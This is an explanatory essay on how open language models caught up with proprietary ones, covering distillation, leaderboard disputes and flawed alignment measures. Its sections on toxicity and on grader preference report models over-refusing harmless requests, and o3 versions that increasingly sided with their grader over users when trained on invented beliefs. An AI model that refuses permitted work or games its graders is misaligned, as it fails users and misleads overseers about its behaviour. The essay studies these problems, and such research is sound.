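Epoch AI estimates that training LLaMA-13B took about 8 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Llama 3 70B took a hundred times as many, and Llama 3.1 405B nearly five hundred times as many, which is more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Developers who closed the gap with GPT-4 did so by spending on a similar scale. Vicuna's $300 tuning run had started from a base model that cost far less to train.

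Open models also improved for reasons other than scale. Mixtral scored more than four points higher than Llama 2 70B, though it took roughly as many operations to train, if Epoch's rather speculative estimate is right. Mixtral had a more efficient design and perhaps better data, but Mistral AI published little about the data, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Meta improved its tuning along with its base models, so this evidence can't separate the effects of the two. The earlier Tülu comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment. Its researchers tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 on the same data, and Llama 2 became a much better assistant. Lambert judged that pretraining still mattered most, but that training on human preferences was also necessary.

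### Imitating the working as well as the answer

Imitation also improved after May 2023. Less than two weeks after the Berkeley paper, a group at Microsoft published *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), which used the same method with different data. The researchers took millions of questions from FLAN, a large collection of academic tasks, and added instructions such as "think step by step" and "justify your answer". ChatGPT answered about five million of them and GPT-4 about one million. The researchers then trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT's explanations, followed by GPT-4's.

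On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7%, against 23.3% for Vicuna-13B and 48.9% for ChatGPT. Orca and Vicuna were tuned from the same base model, so the gap between them is evidence against the idea that imitation can only transfer style. The near-tie with ChatGPT is weaker evidence, because neither model was prompted to write out its reasoning. ChatGPT scored 66.1% when Wang and colleagues gave it worked examples.

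Stability AI applied the recipe to Llama 2 70B in July 2023 and called the result Stable Beluga 2. It scores 116.4 on Epoch's index, three points above Llama 2 and within two points of ChatGPT. The ranges overlap, so the improvement over Llama 2 might be smaller than it looks, or there might be none.

Microsoft's Phi models used imitation earlier, in training the base model. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on filtered web pages and on text that other language models had written for the purpose. Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and took about as much compute to train as LLaMA-13B, but it scores 116.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 99.6 for LLaMA-13B. Training on synthetic text may help more on public benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the 17-point gap may overstate the difference in ability. Even so, with good enough data, a model trained with about as much compute as LLaMA-13B could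 come close to ChatGPT on tests.

The strongest case came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 of its models' answers, most of which included the reasoning. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

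In Epoch AI's October 2025 table, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scores 127.5, the version tuned on R1's answers scores 136.4, and R1 scores 138.0. Imitating R1 had closed about 85% of the gap between Llama and R1. The tuned model's score probably rests on few benchmarks, since Epoch's May 2026 table omits a score for that model, and those benchmarks likely favoured mathematics and science.

DeepSeek also ran a comparison that the Berkeley group had not attempted. It trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly by reinforcement learning and another on R1's worked answers. At that size, imitating the stronger model was more effective. The model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the one trained directly by reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

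These results limit the "style only" conclusion without overturning it. The Berkeley models started from weak base models and were trained on ChatGPT's finished answers to whatever people had happened to ask. The models distilled from R1 started from base models that already had a lot of mathematical knowledge, and were trained on each step of R1's solutions to problems chosen because the answers could be checked. A model can apply a method for solving equations to new equations, but it can't generalize from a single fact in this way. Nothing in the later work suggests that a few hundred thousand examples can supply the facts that a base model lacks.

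### The dispute over distillation

Imitation of American models became a diplomatic issue in 2026. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

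In April, Lambert (2026) had argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that people overrate distillation. He thinks recent progress depends more on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically. He says the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and their followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Cloutier and colleagues give distillation more credit and consider it one of the reasons no laboratory's methods stay secret for long.

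The R1 experiments show that distillation can be very effective, so the accusation is a plausible explanation. They don't show how much any particular Chinese model relied on answers from American models. Outsiders would need the training data to work that out, and the companies publish the weights but not the data.

### Llama 4 and the Arena

People still disputed the rankings of open models after the models had become good. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rating was for an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that people could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

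Epoch's index is consistent with the lower ranking. Maverick scores 133.1, the same as DeepSeek's V3 from the previous December and 12 points below the Gemini model it had seemed to be just behind.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Arena's practices favoured large companies. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the highest-rated one can benefit from luck. If 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will on average be 20 points too high. New votes would gradually remove that advantage, but not the other benefit of private testing, which is learning what voters like.

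The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received under a third. More data gives the big companies more material for tuning their models to voters' tastes. LMArena disputed the paper's figures and conclusions, and said any developer could test models before release. Both sides could be right about testing, since a developer with 27 versions to submit can still benefit more from a rule that is open to everyone.

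The episode resembles Xwin-LM's training on GPT-4's preferences, except that the judges were human voters instead of GPT-4. It also complicates any claim of parity based on Arena ratings from this period, whether the model is open or proprietary.

### How far behind the best proprietary models

By 2025, people usually asked how many months open models trailed the best proprietary model, and hardly anyone still asked whether they matched the original ChatGPT.

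| Source | Period | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 93 days |

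For each day, Epoch takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. This rule is generous, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of the simulated re-runs of the index. If Epoch requires the open model's score to be higher, the lag rises from four months to six.

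Raschka measures an open model's lag from the day a proprietary model first reached the same score. In December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release shows no steady trend, since Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

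Cloutier and colleagues divide the period since ChatGPT into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first proprietary model of each. By their count, that time halved twice, to 8.5 months for OpenAI's o1-preview and then to about five months for Claude Opus 4.5. The first halving assumes that Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to match ChatGPT. If Llama 3 70B or Mixtral matched it earlier, the first interval was three to seven months shorter and the pattern is much less regular.

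The gap between open models and the best models seems to have shrunk in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The open GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The institute's overall estimate of the gap, which includes tests on simulated networks, is four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

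All these figures may make open models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. According to one 2026 estimate based on 17 benchmarks, open models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Some of that difference may come from the testing. To keep the questions private, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose set-ups sometimes make a model perform slightly worse than it should.

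Proprietary developers also don't release some of their best models, so the best public models can be weaker than the best that exist. Nor can anyone measure a gap on a task that has no benchmark. Lambert expects open models to struggle most in fields such as law, accounting and health care, where the training data is private and good tests are scarce.

People who use both open and closed models notice differences that the scores don't reflect. Lambert finds that open models handle long tasks less well and need restarting more often. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work.

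## 2023 to 2026: claims about alignment that rested on the same measures

In 2023 researchers also compared open models with ChatGPT on safety, and some cheaply tuned models scored far better than ChatGPT on one measure, toxic language. Around the same time, a widely cited paper concluded that a thousand examples are enough to align a model, meaning to make it do what people want without causing harm. Like the claims that open models matched ChatGPT, each result rested largely on one summary number.

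### Less toxic than ChatGPT

For their study of Tülu, Wang and colleagues used ToxiGen, a set of prompts meant to elicit hateful remarks about 14 groups of people, including women, Muslims and Native Americans. A separate model classified each reply as toxic or not. They also used TruthfulQA, about 800 questions likely to lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Two more models classified whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and only answers that were both counted. All figures below are percentages.

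| Model | Toxic replies | True answers | Informative answers | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 82.6 | 30.8 | 95.1 | 26.2 |
| Tülu 13B | 0.1 | 47.0 | 94.6 | 41.6 |
| Tülu 65B | 7.7 | 58.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA 30B tuned on ShareGPT | 0.1 | 81.4 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| Tülu on Llama 2 7B | 39.9 | 43.2 | 97.7 | 40.0 |
| ChatGPT | 27.7 | 79.2 | 96.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4 | 10.6 | 82.7 | 99.5 | 82.3 |

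The 13-billion-parameter Tülu almost never produced toxic text, while ChatGPT produced it more than a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues suspected that their models had learned to refuse too readily, declining anything moderately offensive, whereas OpenAI's models balanced refusing against being helpful. This explanation is plausible, but they did not check how often Tülu refused harmless requests.

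Gudibande and colleagues had seen their own models pick up this habit. On another set of prompts, models trained on more ChatGPT answers were less toxic, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The researchers considered this a real advantage of imitation, since a developer with a good base model could get these refusals without paying people to write them.

A refusal counts as non-toxic, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on ToxiGen. TruthfulQA guards against this by requiring informative answers. The 30-billion-parameter model tuned on ShareGPT gave true answers slightly more often than ChatGPT, but often by hedging or declining to say anything useful. It fell 23 points behind when answers also had to be informative.

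The low toxicity also didn't carry over reliably to other base models. When the researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same data, it gave toxic replies more often than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's rate varied widely by the group a prompt was about. It gave toxic replies to 84% of the prompts about women and 78% of those about people with physical disabilities, but to none of those about Native Americans. Two of the 14 groups account for about 40% of its toxic replies.

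To be safer than ChatGPT in a way that matters to users, an open model would have to write less hateful text on request and still help a history teacher explain a racist poster. It would also have to give accurate information and keep refusing when somebody tries to trick it. Tülu 13B did well on hateful text and badly on accuracy. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it would help with requests like the teacher's or resist tricks. Even a model that met all four requirements would be safe only as published, because anyone who downloads it can tune it again.

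### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They chose varied requests but kept the answers in a consistent, helpful style.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and text-davinci-003's in 65%. These figures, like Koala's, include ties. GPT-4's answer was better in the other 57%, so the result was not a claim of parity with GPT-4, though it was impressive for so little data.

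The researchers used this to argue for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Like the Berkeley group, they held that knowledge comes from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches format and style. LIMA's examples came to about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth of LLaMA's pretraining text. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to align any strong base model.

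The LIMA paper had some further evidence. The model lost track of most conversations within three exchanges, but after the researchers added 30 example dialogues to its training data, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. In a separate experiment on 7-billion-parameter models, using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the results, while more varied requests and better answers did.

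The part of the argument about knowledge is convincing. Testing the other part, that more tuning would add little, requires a measure that could detect what more tuning adds. In the 16-fold comparison, ChatGPT rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6, and the main comparison relied on votes. Neither measure would necessarily show whether a model had become better at arithmetic, for example.

The test prompts also suited LIMA. Its researchers split into two groups, one writing training prompts and the other writing 230 of the 300 test prompts. They acknowledged that the groups had been in contact and had come to share some assumptions, despite efforts to prevent it.

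Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the model how to refuse a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA named a medicine and explained how to give it. The experiment shows that a few examples can teach a model to refuse some harmful requests, but with 30 prompts the margin of error on the 80% figure is about 14 percentage points either way, so it gives little evidence of how reliably the model refuses. Zhou and colleagues warned that a hostile prompt or an unlucky sample could often produce a weak answer.

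### A wrong answer in the right style

The most direct test of the hypothesis came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned several Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multihop questions, in which one answer leads to the next. Performance kept improving, roughly according to

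P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. The formula must fail at some point, since no score can exceed 100%, but the scores hadn't levelled off after a thousand examples.

They also tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's thousand examples, and another copy on a thousand examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then chose between the two models' answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

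| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | GPT-4o prefers LIMA version | GPT-4o prefers task version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On school mathematics, the task-tuned model solved 46.5% of the problems and the LIMA version 14.7%, yet the task-tuned model won almost no comparisons. It was right and the LIMA version wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answer on all but at most 15.6% of them, so it must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% (31.8 minus 15.6). The task-tuned model wrote its solutions as a bare series of short questions and answers, which probably looked unhelpful beside a chatty explanation.

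On the multihop questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model. A judge that is sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong is awkward to use, because developers can't tell which it is from its verdicts alone.

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as Zhou and colleagues would have predicted, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples. The total number of mistakes also tracked the number of reasoning errors almost exactly, which adds little because most of the mistakes were reasoning errors to begin with.

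One of their results fits the original hypothesis better than it fits their own conclusion. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. Tuning on multihop questions raised the number of correct answers to direct questions about these events from 8 to 32. The multihop questions contained none of this news, so the tuning can't have supplied the facts. It may have helped the model use knowledge it already had, or made it better at guessing.

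### A narrower version of the hypothesis

Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a new ability. If a model solves three times as many problems after tuning, it may have learned to reason, or tuning may have made it easier to get at reasoning it could already do. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaced the vague question with one that researchers can measure. It defines the complexity of a task as

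C(T | M) = the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on task T when it can use model M.

The program might contain a prompt, training examples or some changes to the weights. In this version, the hypothesis is that C(T | M) is far smaller than C(T), the length of a program that does the task without the model.

Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from pretrained models on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. LIMA's training set, by comparison, is about three megabytes of text. A working program proves that the complexity is at most the program's length, so this part of the result is solid. It supports the idea that pretraining supplies most of the ability.

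The paper also tracked models through training. After pretraining alone, models could perform strongly, but this often required programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training (instruction tuning and the stages that follow it), less than a kilobyte was enough. The larger figures are less certain, because there may be shorter programs that nobody found. Still, they suggest that post-training greatly reduces the program size needed for strong performance, and that "superficial" is a misleading word for it.

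The hypothesis held up in a narrower form when re-tested. Pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, and post-training makes it much easier to access. LIMA's stronger suggestion, that a small set of examples is enough, holds for style but not for reasoning.

*Represented but misread* (November 2026) found another limit. It reports that post-trained models still represented the relevant information about a text, but that in some, including Gemma 3, less of it was available at the point where the model gave its answer. It concludes that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents text, but not for the model as a whole.

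The same paper found that post-training weakened models' ability to recognise their own writing. A 2025 study by Ackerman and Panickssery had found the opposite, that post-training created this ability. Neither study exactly repeats the other, so both may be right about the models they tested, but neither result can be treated as a general rule about post-training. The question has some practical importance because a judge that can recognise its own answers may favour them.

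### What judges reward

By 2024, many papers claimed that their tuning methods made models more helpful, more accurate or less harmful, and supported this mainly with scores from model judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) listed 19 published methods and found that eight papers relied on such scores alone in their main text. It then checked whether the judges' preferences matched direct measurements.

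They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 questions in which a judge compares each answer with GPT-4's. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for comparisons on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

The high correlation for style may exaggerate the problem, because a judge that rates an answer highly overall may also raise its style score. Correctness also had a high correlation. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this difficulty by altering the best-scoring model's answers in one way at a time.

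| Change to every answer | Loss in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic assistant lost nearly its whole score, while one that made an important error in every answer lost about an eighth. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers changed a single fact in each answer but rewrote the tone throughout. They also scored the answers with a small, cheap model, GPT-4o mini. Even so, most people asking about a drug dose or a tax deadline would prefer a correct answer, even a rude one, to a wrong answer.

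For the direct measurements, Feuer and colleagues combined existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety into a set of about 152,000 questions. The next table shows scores for three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each tuned on a different dataset, before and after a second stage of training with DPO.

| First-stage data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
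|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mixture | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

After DPO, the Magpie model's score from the judge was more than three times the Tülu model's, but the Magpie model was worse on knowledge, instruction following and safety.

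DPO raised the judge's score and lowered the knowledge score every time. The changes in instruction following were all within the margin of error. The Magpie model became clearly safer, by 5 points, so the judge's preference was not always misleading. The small safety gain for UltraChat is doubtful, because another table in the same paper lists its safety score after DPO as 46.8, which would be a loss.

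In the first stage of tuning, the size and variety of the dataset predicted scores better than the selection method did, except for the judge's score. This is further evidence against LIMA's advice that a thousand well-chosen examples are enough, and the exception helps explain why that advice looked right to people who measured preferences.

### Safety tests that measure ability

Replacing judges with safety tests only partly solves the problem, because many safety tests mainly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far this was true of common safety tests.

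They first gave each model a single score for general ability. They collected its results on 12 tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, put the tests on a common scale, and found the weighted combination along which the models differed most:

ability of model i = (B · PC₁)_i,

where B is the table of results, with one row per model, and PC₁ holds the weights. For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between ability and each safety test, with higher scores always meaning safer.

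| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 gives the answers high marks | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors prefer the answers | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses despite attempts to trick it | −31% |
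| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary ability tests was about 68%. By that standard, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are ability tests. About half of the safety tests in the study tracked ability in this way, so a company can raise its scores on them by training a larger model and then announce progress on safety. The researchers called this "safetywashing".

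When scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with capability, a high score is no evidence that anyone has found a way to make models safe beyond making them more capable. The improvement is still real, since a more capable model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more useful and probably less harmful. But capability doesn't improve every safety measure. Some correlations were negative, and more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

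Sometimes the formula behind a score causes the mixing. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better, and for a simple right-or-wrong prediction it splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p),

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Its first part is 0 and its second is 0.24. Another always says 99% and is right 90% of the time. Its first part is 0.008 and its second is 0.09, for a total of about 0.098. The second model gets the better score although it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the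 first part alone had a correlation of 20%.

Results on TruthfulQA also depend heavily on the test's format. Wang and colleagues had models write their answers and found that larger models did no better, giving more correct facts but hedging more. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, in which a model can't hedge, and found that more capable models did much better.

### When preferences track real improvement

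Ren and colleagues criticized preference scores for following ability too closely, while Feuer and colleagues criticized the scores for following style. Both can be right, because the two groups compared different sets of models. Ren and colleagues used models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. In their main experiments, Feuer and colleagues compared different tunings of one 8-billion-parameter model.

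In a simple model of this, a preference score is the sum of ability and style, which vary independently. Its correlation with ability is then

s_a / √(s_a² + s_s²),

where s_a and s_s are the standard deviations of ability and style among the models. If ability varies by 10 points and style by 3, the correlation is 0.96. If all the models come from the same base, so that ability varies by only 1 point while style still varies by 3, it falls to 0.32. The judge hasn't changed at all, but its scores have become a poor guide to ability.

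Preference scores detect large improvements quite well, including the first big step from a base model to an assistant. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models stayed on task far better than the base models did, and the crowd workers were right to like that. In Wang and colleagues' study, careful raters preferred the 65-billion-parameter Tülu to the 7-billion-parameter one, and to a model of the same size tuned only on human-written data. In both comparisons, the preferred model also had the higher exam average.

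Human votes also seem to track measured ability better than model judges do. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena ratings had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of tests with known answers, while Arena-Hard-Auto scores had correlations of 0.51 and 0.40. Eight models are too few to be sure of the difference, but it would be a mistake to dismiss all preference results because the parity claims failed.

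### How alignment claims differ from parity claims

Style was a distraction in the parity claims, which were about whether an open model knew as much as ChatGPT, but in alignment it is sometimes what people want. If ChatGPT avoids writing hateful text by politely declining, a model that copies only the refusal protects an ordinary user about as well, even if it doesn't understand why the request was harmful. It may need that understanding when someone words the request in an unfamiliar way.

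Average quality was also a reasonable measure for comparing chatbots, but many safety problems are rare, so a model could match ChatGPT in every vote and still be much less safe. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in 200 requests. A test of 300 prompts, the size of LIMA's, would have a 22% chance of missing the problem entirely. A service that answers a million requests a day would give dangerous advice about 5,000 times a day.

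Better base models eventually made open models as capable as ChatGPT, but they can't be relied on to close the gap for the alignment claims. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that sycophancy and the risk of misuse grow with ability.

A model may also learn to try to please its grader. Researchers making the 2023 comparisons did not have to consider this possibility, although training on a judge's preferences had already made models more likely to produce what judges like. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to test for it. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader rewards a certain way of writing loops in code, and the model starts writing loops that way. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users want such loops too. The behaviour is the same in both cases,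 so scores cannot be used to distinguish them.

The researchers therefore used invented documents to train versions of OpenAI's o3 model to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another, then observed which the model did. The versions came from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training, and the later ones sided with the grader more often. This was a single run without safety training, so the result may not apply to models that have had it, but a model that sides with the grader would do well on almost any test it recognised as one.
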